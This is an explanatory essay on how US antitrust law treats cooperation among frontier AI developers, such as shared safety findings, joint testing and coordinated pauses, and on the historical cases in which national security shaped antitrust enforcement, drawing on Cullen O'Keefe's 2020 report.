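# National security arguments and the antitrust treatment of AI cooperation

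## Antitrust law, AI cooperation and the origins of O'Keefe's report

US antitrust law protects competition between firms. It limits what rivals may agree to, which companies may merge, and how a dominant company may defend its position. It applies to AI developers, meaning the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as it does to any other business. These rivals sometimes want to cooperate on safety, and some of that cooperation resembles, in legal form, the cartels that antitrust law is meant to break up.

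US officials have in the past let national security concerns influence antitrust decisions. Cullen O'Keefe collected the precedents in *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI?* (2020) and asked what they imply for AI firms. Security concerns can change an antitrust outcome when the government decides whom to sue, when lawyers argue in merger review or in court, and when a statute formally protects an agreement. These are all departures from the ordinary rules, which an AI developer's lawyers have to consider first.

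### Agreements, mergers and who can sue

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade or commerce". Read literally, it would ban many ordinary business contracts, so courts use two main tests to apply it.

Under the per se rule, certain agreements between competitors, such as price fixing and dividing markets, are illegal whatever their justification. The plaintiff has to prove that the agreement existed. Most other agreements come under the rule of reason, which requires a court to weigh the harm to competition against the benefits to it. The plaintiff first has to show harm. The defendants can answer with a benefit, such as a product that neither firm could have made alone, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same thing. Much of the dispute in a section 1 case is over which test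 applies.

The important category for AI safety is the output restriction, an agreement among competitors to limit what they produce, develop or offer. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, calls output restrictions the paradigm of what antitrust law prohibits, and cites the Supreme Court's statement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that they are ordinarily illegal per se. Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a developer that decides alone to delay a model does not violate it.

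A separate statute, the Clayton Act of 1914, covers mergers and prohibits acquisitions of stock or assets that may substantially lessen competition. Companies must report large deals to the government before closing them, so the government usually reviews deals in advance and can negotiate changes or sue to block them.

Two federal agencies enforce antitrust law. The Department of Justice (DOJ) has primary responsibility for the Sherman Act, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which also reaches anticompetitive agreements. Both agencies review mergers. State attorneys general can also sue, and federal decisions not to act do not bind them. Private parties who have suffered a loss can sue for three times its amount (treble damages), often as a class.

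A promise of leniency from Washington therefore protects companies less than it might seem to. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) describes a suit, reported on September 21, 2026, that accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paid subscribers. Although the accusation does not establish that any such agreement existed, the legal risk is no longer hypothetical.

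### Public safety as a defense: the *Professional Engineers* case

The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics once barred its members from competitive bidding. The federal government sued, and the society defended the ban on grounds of public safety. It argued that price competition would produce deceptively low bids and tempt engineers who had won work at too low a price to do it badly.

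In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected this defense. It held that Congress had already judged competition to be good for the public, and that courts may not reopen that judgment one industry at a time. The justices therefore did not need to decide whether cheap engineering was dangerous. O'Keefe (2021), in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, quotes the Court's statement that exempting dangerous products from the Sherman Act would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

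Under the rule of reason, then, courts may consider only effects on competition. A safety benefit can help a defendant if it also benefits competition, for instance by giving buyers information they lack. The Court left room for ethical norms that regulate and promote competition in this way, and O'Keefe's self-regulation paper builds on that opening.

People who favor agreements against "racing" in AI argue that competition over capabilities leads developers to invest too little in safety, which puts the public at risk. O'Keefe points out that the engineers' society made essentially the same argument and lost.

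Felstead does not think the parallel settles the matter, and suggests that a court might be more lenient with AI developers because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not parties to any transaction. The second reason may hurt the defense more than it helps. O'Keefe reads a later case, *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), as requiring that the benefits used to justify a restraint reach the product's consumers, so protection for bystanders would not count.

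Antitrust specialists still disagree on how much this matters in practice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected anonymous answers from a panel of experts in November 2026. One contributor wrote that *Professional Engineers* arguably bars agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against competitive harm at all. Another thought that ordinary rule-of-reason analysis can handle legitimate cooperation. Both can be right, because an agreement that barely affects competition needs no safety defense. The difficulty begins with agreements that work by suppressing competition.

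*Professional Engineers* also fits a wider change in how lawyers and economists understood the purpose of antitrust. According to O'Keefe, the dominant view since the late 1970s has been that antitrust should mainly promote efficient markets by keeping firms from extracting monopoly rents, the extra profits that come from a lack of competition. This view is associated with the Chicago school of economics. One of its best-known statements, Robert Bork's *The Antitrust Paradox*, appeared in the same year as the ruling. The US government took a similar position in 2016, when it told the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, that the public interest is best served by "focusing exclusively on competition considerations", including in merger review.

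The efficiency view had prominent critics by 2020, including the presidential candidates Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders, and O'Keefe noted that broader antitrust goals could leave more room for security arguments. Under the efficiency view, though, national security, like the engineers' concern for public safety, may be a very good reason for an agreement but is not an argument about competition.

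### Which kinds of AI cooperation carry risk

Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, examine fourteen forms of AI cooperation under European Union law. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, concentrates on direct dealings between US developers. For American law, it is useful to order agreements by how directly they limit what their members sell.

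Sharing safety findings is near the bottom of the scale. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement under which member firms share information. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) note in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* that exchanges between competitors can violate antitrust law, depending on what they share and why. A report that a certain type of prompt defeats a model's safeguards is of little use to firms that want to limit competition, but sharing release schedules makes it easier for rivals to avoid competing on launch dates.

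Joint testing requires closer contact. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety evaluations on each other's models, which they announced on August 27. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports that the tests covered publicly available models and checked whether they made up facts or showed misalignment, meaning behavior their builders did not intend. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that the companies may have left out unreleased models for fear of regulators. This is a guess, and commercial secrecy would explain the choice equally well. Testing models before release is more useful for safety, but it is also when a rival would learn the most about a competitor's plans.

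Common standards, such as an agreed test for dangerous capabilities with a score above which no member releases a model, raise the risk again. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the Supreme Court observed that an agreement on a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make or sell certain products. It also recognized that safety standards can help competition when they rest on objective expert judgment and the procedure keeps out members with a stake in stifling rivals. Most lower courts have therefore used the rule of reason. *Governing AI Without Agencies* describes self-regulatory bodies that could audit their members and punish breaches through certification or market access, and it treats antitrust as the central limit on them. Such enforcement raises the risk somewhat because it can keep a competitor's product off the market.

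The hardest case is the coordinated pause, in which AI developers agree to halt or delay specified development or release for safety reasons. Felstead examines a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Under this scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. The developers then investigate and reduce the danger, and resume work once the models meet defined safety thresholds.

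The legal risk depends on how firmly the developers bind themselves. If each decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor who triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend than a direct pact, although a failed test at one firm still reduces another firm's output. A formal pact between the developers risks being treated as per se illegal. Notification, verification and penalties for defection would make a pause work, but they are also good evidence of an agreement among competitors.

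OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, contains a milder version of the pause. In its "Assist Clause", the company promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. According to Felstead, OpenAI could decide unilaterally to stop competing, but the other project would presumably have to consent to the assistance, and that may create an agreement to restrict output. The clause is vague enough that it may never take effect.

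By 2026 an AI company was also discussing the pause proposed in research papers. The Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, wrote that the company expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive asked in September for antitrust permission to coordinate a slower pace.

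Equity and cloud partnerships mostly join a supplier and a customer, so the per se rule seldom applies. Microsoft, for example, invested in OpenAI while also selling it computing power. With these deals, enforcers worry about control of scarce inputs. *Generative AI Drawing the US Battle Lines* (2024) lists these inputs as data, computing power and specialized staff, and describes regulators as particularly suspicious of the many investments and collaborations involving the largest technology firms.

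A full merger permanently removes a competitor or joins two stages of production. In December 2021 the FTC sued to stop Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, from buying the chip designer Arm, and the companies abandoned the deal two months later. Hua and Belfield include mergers among the ways AI companies might build trust with one another, but a safety motive would face the same objection in merger review as it did in *Professional Engineers*.

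The antitrust risk is serious for pauses and modest for most other forms of cooperation, at least in theory. Hua and Belfield conclude that carefully structured cooperation should not raise serious concerns in Europe, where the main prohibition has an express exemption for agreements whose efficiencies outweigh their harm. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act has no equivalent clause.

Lawyers may prevent even low-risk cooperation. Bullock and colleagues, who are legal scholars, expect that without guidance or legal protection, in-house legal teams will refuse any significant contact between rank-and-file staff at rival developers. The joint tests of 2025 suggest that this prediction was too strong. The companies' complaints about antitrust also call for caution, since the companies would profit from looser rules. One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's contributors recalled a long history of industries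 setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

### The report and the two works around it

O'Keefe approached this problem in two ways in the summer of 2020. In his self-regulation paper, which was in manuscript by July 7, he asks whether a professional code of ethics against building unsafe AI could earn rule-of-reason review. He accepts that antitrust law is about competition and tries to make room for safety within that framework. In his national security report, he instead examines what the government has done when a noneconomic concern was at stake.

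Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Centre for the Governance of AI published the report in July 2020. Later works sometimes give 2021, but O'Keefe cites his own manuscript of July 7, 2020 and describes the FTC's case against the chipmaker Qualcomm as undecided, which places the report before an appeals court ruled on the case in August 2020. At the time, he was a research scientist for policy at OpenAI and a research affiliate of both the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Legal Priorities Project, a legal research group. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and Open Philanthropy, two funders of work on AI risk, paid for part of the research. He was therefore writing about the legal risks facing an industry that employed him, though his case studies cite court records and published histories that others can check.

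The self-regulation paper now appears in the working paper series of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organization, where it is dated September 2021. In July 2024 LawAI published the memo by Charlie Bullock, Suzanne Van Arsdale, Mackenzie Arnold, Matthijs Maas and Christoph Winter, which surveys existing legal powers the US government could use to oversee advanced AI. Its antitrust section discusses voluntary safety agreements between developers and cites O'Keefe's report for the point that national security has often been a factor in antitrust decisions. O'Keefe has since left OpenAI, and LawAI's page *Cullen O'Keefe* lists him as its managing director of research.

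## How national security has changed enforcement decisions

The cases O'Keefe collected run from the First World War to 2015. In most of them, the main question was whether the executive branch would bring an antitrust case, drop it or settle it on easy terms.

### How O'Keefe chose and coded the cases

O'Keefe searched the secondary literature, and to a lesser extent court decisions, for discussions of antitrust in national security and foreign policy settings. He tried to include every case for which he found substantial discussion of security's influence on enforcement. He left out cases where security played a minor part, such as the Microsoft litigation, in which a judge told the parties to hurry their settlement talks because of the September 11 attacks. He uses "national security" to include foreign policy, so the term covers a diplomatic dispute over air fares as well as a wartime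 rubber shortage.

He then coded each case on five features. The first, directness, is whether the security concern was about the same conduct that raised the antitrust concern. In his example, a company that sells both guns and butter wants to merge with another butter seller. If the government uses the merger as leverage to get cheaper guns, it is using antitrust indirectly. If the company wanted to merge with another gun seller, the same demand would be direct. The second, activeness, is whether the government sued or threatened to sue (active), or held back or dropped a case (passive). He also recorded whether the president was involved, whether security and economic considerations pointed to opposite outcomes, and, if so, which prevailed.

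O'Keefe acknowledges that he is not a historian by training and may have missed cases. He also notes that officials may have left no accessible record of such a sensitive subject, and that where he found no evidence that a president took part, he assumed the president did not. He warns that conclusions from so few cases are very uncertain. He says at the start that there are twelve cases, but he lists and counts only eleven.

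| Case, with O'Keefe's date | Directness | Activeness | President involved | Winner, if security and economics conflicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German sabotage plots (1916) | Direct | Active | No | No conflict |
| Military optical instruments (1940) | Direct | Active | No | No conflict |
| Synthetic rubber (1942) | Direct | Active | Yes | No conflict |
| Union Pacific Railroad (1943) | Indirect | Passive | Yes | Security |
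| Oil cartel (1952) | Both | Both | Yes | Security, generally |
| United Fruit in Guatemala (1953) | Indirect | Both | Yes | Security, generally |
| Uranium cartel (1972) | Direct | Passive | No (speculative) | Security (speculative) |
| AT&T breakup (1974) | Direct | Active | Yes | Economics |
| Transatlantic air travel (1984) | Both | Passive | Yes | Security |
| Defense industry mergers (1985–99) | Direct | Both | No | No conflict, generally |
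| Pentagon merger-review proposal (2015) | Direct | Passive | No | Economics |

The rows differ greatly in how much they cover. The row for defense mergers covers many deals. McLaughlin (2024), in *National Security and Competition*, reports that the agencies approved more than 300 defense mergers between 1979 and 1994 and litigated four.

### Synthetic rubber and the wartime moratorium

In the 1920s, Standard Oil and the German chemical company I.G. Farben agreed that I.G. Farben would stay out of oil and Standard would stay out of chemicals. In 1937, under these agreements, Standard gave I.G. Farben the rights and technical knowledge for butyl, a synthetic rubber. Butyl was cheaper and better than the rubber Germany had been making, and the Nazi government needed rubber to rearm.

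Standard did not get the equivalent in return. It repeatedly asked how to make Buna, I.G. Farben's synthetic rubber, but the Nazi government refused to allow the disclosure. I.G. Farben transferred its Buna patents to companies the two firms jointly owned in the United States, which kept the US government from seizing them as enemy property, but I.G. Farben kept the manufacturing knowledge to itself. Meanwhile, Standard refused to reveal its own process to the US Navy and the British government.

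After the attack on Pearl Harbor, Japan cut the United States off from its main supply of natural rubber. Thurman Arnold, the head of DOJ's Antitrust Division, brought a case against Standard to open up the production of synthetic rubber. The case ended in 1942 in a consent decree, which is a settlement that a court approves and can enforce. Standard had to end its relations with I.G. Farben. Until the end of the war, the jointly owned companies had to license the patents without royalties to anyone who asked. Ten individual defendants pleaded guilty to criminal charges and paid fines of $5,000 each.

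O'Keefe finds no conflict between security and economics in this case. Dividing a market violates the Sherman Act in peacetime too, so DOJ did not need a security argument to win. The war explains why DOJ picked this case and why it wanted free licenses. The two earlier cases in the table are similar. In 1940, for instance, DOJ acted against Bausch & Lomb and the German firm Carl Zeiss, which had divided the market for military optics.

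The rubber case was also part of a compromise in which President Roosevelt agreed to suspend other antitrust investigations so that companies could concentrate on war production. A longtime Antitrust Division lawyer quoted by O'Keefe recalled that the moratorium lasted from March 1942 to June 1945 and postponed about 25 matters. Arnold nevertheless tried to prosecute railroads and the chairman of Union Pacific for price fixing in 1943. The administration blocked him, citing national defense, and he resigned.

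For many companies, this wartime policy only delayed prosecution. Roosevelt's administration also suspended the statute of limitations, and DOJ brought many cartel cases after the war. Still, O'Keefe's table has one row for the rubber prosecution and one for Union Pacific, although the Union Pacific row represents a policy that stopped about two dozen matters. Counting matters instead of episodes would make the wartime record look much more lenient.

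### The oil cartel

Officials on both sides of the oil cartel case made national security arguments. Seven companies, five of them American, had been dividing markets and fixing oil prices since the 1920s. Governments had largely tolerated this because they depended on the oil.

In 1951 Iran nationalized the property of the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, now BP. Britain responded by boycotting Iranian oil, which left the United States responsible for keeping Europe supplied. American companies would have to coordinate to do this, which raised an antitrust problem. The Departments of State and the Interior wanted President Truman to exempt the companies under the Defense Production Act, whose section 708 still provides for such agreements. DOJ and the FTC objected, but Truman granted the exemption, which lasted until 1952. The companies also obtained a clause excusing them from anything that conflicted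 with their earlier obligations.

On June 23, 1952, Truman ordered a criminal grand jury investigation of the cartel against the advice of his security officials. He had decided that the cartel did more harm to American interests than an investigation would.

The dispute reached the National Security Council, the president's committee of senior foreign policy and defense officials, in January 1953. The Department of Justice's *The Grand Jury Investigation of the International Oil Cartel* called the cartel "a serious threat to our national security". Judging by the prices they charged one another, at least three American companies had overcharged a US foreign aid agency by about $70 million in roughly three years. Cartel members also colluded when they bid for military contracts abroad. The department thought the cartel discouraged drilling in the United States too, which left the country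 more dependent on oil that an enemy could cut off.

State and Defense made the opposite case in *Security and International Issues Arising From the Current Situation in Petroleum*, written jointly with the Department of the Interior. They described American oil operations in the Middle East as, in practice, instruments of US foreign policy. They argued that a criminal indictment would help Soviet propaganda and could encourage Venezuela and Middle Eastern countries to nationalize their oil, as Iran had done. But they also feared that dropping the matter entirely would make the government look hypocritical, since it praised free competition. They recommended ending the grand jury investigation and bringing a civil suit instead, which could be settled quietly. Interior agreed with the analysis but took no position on the recommendations.

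On January 12, eight days before he left office, Truman (1953) wrote to his attorney general that "the interest of national security might be best served" by civil litigation, provided the companies handed over the documents the grand jury had demanded. According to a National Security Council minute in the State Department's files, the secretary of state accepted the end of the criminal case but warned that a civil suit could seriously damage foreign relations unless DOJ handled it carefully.

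The civil case shrank under President Eisenhower. His administration wanted the companies to form a consortium to produce Iranian oil, but they would not join without antitrust immunity. DOJ agreed, although it was unclear whether it had the authority to grant immunity outside the Defense Production Act. To avoid contradicting itself, the Antitrust Division then dropped its allegations about production and refining. It eventually settled with three of the companies and in 1968 dropped the suit against the last two American defendants.

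The Department of Justice (DOJ) had estimated that a civil case would take four to six years, compared with twelve to fifteen months for a criminal one. The civil case took about fifteen years. This is the best-documented example in O'Keefe's collection, since a president put his reason in writing. It also shows a weakness in the coding, which counts the case as a win for "security" because State and Defense prevailed over DOJ, even though DOJ had a security argument too.

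### United Fruit in Guatemala

The United Fruit Company had nearly 65 percent of the US banana market by the mid-1950s, and it owned large plantations in Guatemala. Between 1952 and 1954, the left-wing government of Jacobo Árbenz seized and redistributed 400,000 acres of the company's land. DOJ had just completed a preliminary investigation of United Fruit's monopoly and found ample grounds to sue.

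United Fruit asked for leniency because of the dispute with Árbenz. In May 1953 a company vice president told the State Department that people abroad would assume the worst about an American company if its own government sued it. In June the National Security Council's planning board reached a similar view in a report that the College of Wooster excerpts. DOJ had told the board that the company's violations were pervasive. They included price fixing and reserving unneeded cargo space so that competitors could not ship their bananas. The board still advised that a suit would harm security "regardless of the merits" because it would appear to prove Árbenz right. DOJ held off on suing for a year.

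The council returned to the question on June 17, 1954, the day before a US-backed force invaded Guatemala to overthrow Árbenz. The minutes, which the College of Wooster also quotes, show that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles no longer objected. He thought a suit might help, since many Central American countries believed that US foreign policy existed only to protect the fruit company. Eisenhower said that DOJ should sue if the company had broken the law, as it seemed to have done. Allen Dulles, the CIA director, preferred to wait about a month, by which time the situation in Guatemala "would have been clarified".

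O'Keefe writes that the State Department changed its mind after the coup. The minutes show that it did so slightly earlier, though Allen Dulles's remark suggests that the coup was already a factor. Soon after DOJ sued, the State Department pressed for a mild settlement. DOJ refused, but the case still ended in a modest consent decree. *Antitrust at the Water's Edge* (Khula 2003), the history O'Keefe relies on, concludes that security concerns dictated the case from beginning to end.

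This is O'Keefe's only example of the government treating a company more harshly to serve an unrelated security aim. He admits that it is an imperfect example, because DOJ began the investigation for purely economic reasons. The minutes weaken it further, because Eisenhower's stated reason was that the company seemed to have broken the law, and Dulles offered the diplomatic benefit as an additional argument. On this reading, security officials delayed a justified suit and then let it proceed.

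### Uranium, AT&T and transatlantic air fares

The evidence that national security affected enforcement is weaker in the uranium case. In 1972, producers outside the United States and their governments formed a cartel to fix the price of yellowcake, a processed form of uranium ore. DOJ learned of the cartel in 1978 and charged one American participant, Gulf Oil, but no foreign companies. Gulf pleaded no contest and paid $40,000.

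Australia, Canada and Britain had complained to the State Department about the investigation, and a history of the cartel raises the suspicion that DOJ was lenient for diplomatic reasons. DOJ denied taking orders from the State Department. Part of the leniency also has a legal explanation. DOJ could charge only a misdemeanor because Gulf's conduct predated a 1975 law that increased the penalties. O'Keefe considers it speculative that national security prevailed in this case.

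AT&T is the clearest case in which a security argument lost. DOJ sued in 1974 to break up the Bell telephone system, and the Reagan administration inherited the suit. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged the attorney general to dismiss it, and in 1981 he told a Senate committee that AT&T's network was the most important one serving the country's strategic forces. William Baxter, who ran the Antitrust Division, continued the case, and Reagan sided with him.

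In 1984 Reagan told DOJ to halt a grand jury investigation into the collapse of Laker Airways, a British airline that sold cheap tickets between London and New York. Laker had failed in 1982, and its liquidators accused British and American competitors of coordinating low prices to drive it out of business. The British government was trying to privatize one of the accused airlines, British Airways, and it retaliated against the investigation by refusing to approve American carriers' discount fares.

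### What the eleven cases support

The first of O'Keefe's four conclusions is that security considerations entered antitrust enforcement many times over about a century. His cases establish this, but they cannot show how often it happened, because he collected only cases in which security had come up.

The second conclusion is that the government rarely uses antitrust enforcement to pursue an unrelated security aim. O'Keefe counts indirect uses in four of the eleven cases (Union Pacific, the oil cartel, United Fruit and air travel). Only United Fruit involved tougher treatment; in the other three, unrelated concerns made the government more lenient. This matters to him because a government could use the threat of a suit to make a technology company give up a commitment such as refusing to build weapons. He thinks this would break with historical norms. The record is less reassuring about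 threats than about lawsuits, since a private threat that works never leads to a case.

The president was involved in five of the seven conflicts, all except the uranium cartel and the Pentagon's 2015 proposal. O'Keefe finds this involvement largely unobjectionable, because the president is the country's chief law enforcement official. But it makes enforcement hard to predict. Truman ordered a criminal investigation of the oil companies and asked for it to end less than seven months later. A president also cannot fully protect companies. Reagan could halt the grand jury in the Laker case, but the liquidators' private suit continued.

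O'Keefe's most debatable conclusion is that economics has come to matter more over time. Security concerns prevailed in all four conflicts that he dates between 1940 and 1972, but in only one of the three later ones. He admits that the sample is small but considers the trend meaningful because it coincides with the rise of the Chicago school.

O'Keefe's seven conflicts are weak evidence of a change over time. Economic considerations prevailed in two of them, both among the three most recent. There are 21 ways to pick two cases out of seven, and in three of these both cases are among the latest three. If the wins were spread at random over time, the pattern would appear with probability 3/21, or about 0.14.

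Redating the uranium case weakens the pattern further. O'Keefe generally dates a case from the start of significant enforcement, but he dates this one to 1972, when the cartel formed. By his own account, DOJ did not learn of the cartel until 1978. If the case is dated to 1978, security won all three early conflicts and two of the four later ones, and the probability of both economic wins falling in the later group by chance rises to 6/21 (about 0.29). Security's win in the uranium case would also date from the same year as *Professional Engineers* and Bork's book.

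One of the two economic wins was a dispute over which agency should have power over mergers, not an enforcement case. In late 2015, after Lockheed Martin acquired the helicopter maker Sikorsky, the Pentagon began drafting legislation that would let it review defense mergers independently, because it thought antitrust enforcers were too lenient. DOJ and the FTC replied in April 2016 that their existing guidelines were flexible enough, and the Pentagon withdrew the proposal. Without this dispute, AT&T is the only economic win among six conflicts, and it would fall in the later half of them by chance 50 percent of the time.

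The historical record is also biased toward O'Keefe's trend. Security officials may lose an argument in public, as Weinberger did, but when they win, an investigation may simply end and the documents can stay secret for decades. The State Department did not publish the 1953 report on United Fruit until 1983. A researcher in 2020 could therefore find security officials' victories from the 1950s much more easily than any from the 2000s. Some leniency may leave no documents, because DOJ's lawyers can judge for themselves which cases would embarrass the State Department.

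Even so, the trend may be real. *Professional Engineers* and the efficiency view are independent reasons to expect security arguments to lose ground, and the case count adds little to them. O'Keefe suggests another possible cause, that security mattered less after the Cold War and without another total war. He notes that the trend might reverse if security regained the importance it had in the twentieth century. One hint of this is a claim, reported by The Washington Times (2025), that US intelligence agencies had urged DOJ to support a merger between the network equipment makers HPE and Juniper to help them compete with China's Huawei.

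## What security arguments can do in merger review and in court

Officials deciding whether to sue can give national security as much weight as the president allows. Judges have less freedom, because *Professional Engineers* limits them to considering effects on competition. O'Keefe's legal argument is about how much of a security claim courts can take into account.

### Which security claims count

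O'Keefe points out that the US government is also a customer. If two military suppliers merge and raise their prices, the government pays more, and antitrust law treats that as an ordinary harm to a buyer. A security claim of this kind is cognizable, meaning a court may consider it, but the court must still balance it against any efficiencies. Other antitrust principles also still apply. For example, a company may generally refuse to sell to the Pentagon, and a monopoly is legal unless the company gained or kept it through anticompetitive conduct.

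An argument about rivalry with China counts only if the lawyer restates it as a claim about what consumers, including the government, will pay or receive. O'Keefe concludes that the security claim is then superfluous, because the harm to consumers is a sufficient argument by itself.

His imaginary company, which sells guns to the government and butter to the public, shows which security arguments a court may consider. Suppose it wants to buy another gun maker. The Pentagon can object that it will have fewer bidders and pay more, and the company can answer that the combined factories will make better guns for less. A court may weigh both points, but it cannot approve the merger simply because a bigger American gun maker would worry an enemy. Now suppose the company wants to buy another butter maker. The Pentagon's wish for cheaper guns is not a reason to block that merger, because it has no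 bearing on the price of butter.

O'Keefe still allows security a role before a case reaches court. Because enforcers have limited staff, he thinks they may reasonably look harder at conduct that harms both consumers and security. He objects to letting security override the economic analysis. In practice, this limit restrains DOJ more when it sues than when it holds back, because it must prove economic harm in court even if it sued for security reasons, but doesn't have to prove anything to drop a suit.

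### The Pentagon as a customer

The defense mergers of 1985–99 are a good test of this argument. US defense spending began to fall in 1985 and fell further after the Cold War. Contractors had more capacity than work, and they merged in unprecedented numbers. Some critics in the industry thought antitrust review was pointless because a single powerful buyer already controlled prices. Enforcers and courts rejected this view, although they listened to the Pentagon as they would to any large customer. Until 1994 the Pentagon took no formal position on mergers, and its officials testified on both sides.

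That year the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on the mergers and opposed an exemption for them. According to O'Keefe, the board found that most security claims were really claims about efficiency, such as that the merged company could make a better product for less or keep up long-term research. There might also be rare mergers that the Pentagon considered essential even though they reduced competition and saved no money. The board thought *Professional Engineers* ruled out defending such mergers on security grounds, but it noticed that judges seemed to consider the argument anyway.

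The board found that courts had never allowed an otherwise illegal defense merger on the grounds that national security outweighed the harm to competition. It advised the Pentagon to take security concerns to the antitrust enforcers instead, who could consider them when deciding whom to sue.

This finding is weaker evidence than it seems because it would not count any merger that Pentagon support kept out of court. Between 1979 and 1994, enforcers litigated only four defense mergers and approved more than 300.

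In *FTC v. Alliant Techsystems* (1992), the FTC asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops a merger while the case continues, to keep Alliant from combining with another supplier of 120-millimeter ammunition to the Army. The companies argued that national security outweighed the public interest in competition. According to McLaughlin, the court considered whether the Army could protect itself if the merger went through. The Army would tie the supplier's profit to its costs, but the court thought that a company without a competitor would have less reason to keep those costs down. Sponsoring a new supplier would require large investments, and bringing work in-house could require up to 300 more staff. The court rejected the companies' argument and blocked the merger.

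In *FTC v. Imo Industries* (1989), a court blocked a merger even though it found that the deal "could be in the interest of a strong national defense". The government lost a similar case in 2022, when it tried to stop Booz Allen Hamilton from merging with EverWatch. They were the only two companies competing for a National Security Agency (NSA) contract, but the court believed that the contract's terms would let the agency control the merged company's profit. This kind of argument, that a powerful buyer can protect itself, had failed in *Alliant*. In both cases the argument was about competition, as O'Keefe's rule requires.

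McLaughlin expects real conflicts between security and competition to be rare because price, quality and capacity usually determine a merger's effect on both. He advises lawyers to restate security arguments as competitive effects unless the merger poses a glaring danger, such as losing control of a critical technology. *Imo* suggests that a court may accept a security benefit and still not let it decide the case.

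Companies have done better with security arguments before a case reaches court. In 2006 Boeing and Lockheed Martin combined their rocket launch businesses in the United Launch Alliance, although they were the government's only two providers of medium-to-heavy launches. The OECD's *National security considerations in competition enforcement* (2026) reports that the Pentagon supported the venture on security grounds. The FTC accepted that the venture would improve reliability and cleared it with limits on sharing sensitive information. The OECD notes that the FTC would have found it difficult to challenge the deal in court unless the Pentagon supported the challenge.

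### FTC v. Qualcomm

Qualcomm makes the modem chips that connect phones to cellular networks, and it owns patents that phone makers need in order to follow cellular standards. In 2017 the FTC sued, alleging that Qualcomm used its dominance in chips to obtain better terms for its patents and to harm rival chipmakers. A district court agreed in May 2019 and ordered Qualcomm to change its licensing practices worldwide.

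The U.S. Department of Justice then sided with Qualcomm against the FTC. Its *United States’ Statement of Interest Concerning Qualcomm’s Motion for Partial Stay* (2019) argued that the injunction "would significantly impact U.S. national security" by cutting Qualcomm's research spending and weakening the country's position in 5G, the next generation of mobile networks. Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's under secretary for acquisition, added that harming Qualcomm could undermine efforts to reduce China's dominance in 5G. The FTC replied that the court could not legally consider these arguments, and that they were also wrong, since antitrust law assumes that competition makes an industry more innovative. If Qualcomm's strength served the national interest, the government could support the company by other means.

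On August 23, 2019, the appeals court suspended key parts of the injunction until it could hear the case. The Ninth Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Qualcomm Incorporated* (2019) cited the Defense and Energy Departments' warnings about national security and called the case unique because the government was divided. AP (2019) also reported that the case pitted US agencies against one another. A court deciding whether to suspend an injunction during an appeal considers the public interest separately from the merits, so the security argument helped Qualcomm get a delay but did not become a defense to the antitrust charge.

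In its final ruling in *FTC v. Qualcomm*, on August 11, 2020, the court decided the case on ordinary antitrust grounds, although the 2024 LawAI memo can be read as saying that security influenced the ruling. Judge Consuelo Callahan's opinion vacated the judgment and reversed the injunction (Callahan, 2020). Justia's *Federal Trade Commission v. Qualcomm Inc* (2020) summarizes the question as whether the FTC had met its burden under the rule of reason. According to the OECD, the court found that the FTC had not adequately shown harm to rivals' opportunities, and it did not rely on national security.

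A public split of this kind may become less likely. Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* (2026) reports that a Supreme Court decision has left the FTC as beholden to the White House as DOJ is. If both agencies answer to the president, one may drop its case, and then no judge would hear the security argument.

### The HPE–Juniper settlement

In January 2025 DOJ sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) from buying Juniper Networks for $14 billion. The two companies were the second- and third-largest US suppliers of wireless networks for large organizations. Together with the leader, Cisco, they controlled over 70 percent of the market.

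*Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the case ended, based on evidence that a group of states obtained. DOJ's Antitrust Division wanted HPE to sell Juniper's wireless business, and HPE refused. At a June 5 meeting, Gail Slater, who ran the division, rejected HPE's argument that creating a national champion would help US security.

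HPE was already looking for support elsewhere. On May 21, its chief operating and legal officer and a lobbyist had met the deputy director of the CIA and a senior Pentagon official. The company also contacted the NSA. After the June meeting, it bypassed the division and appealed to DOJ's leadership. Later that month, the CIA director and other intelligence officials expressed support for HPE. The parties settled on June 27, less than two weeks before the trial was due to start.

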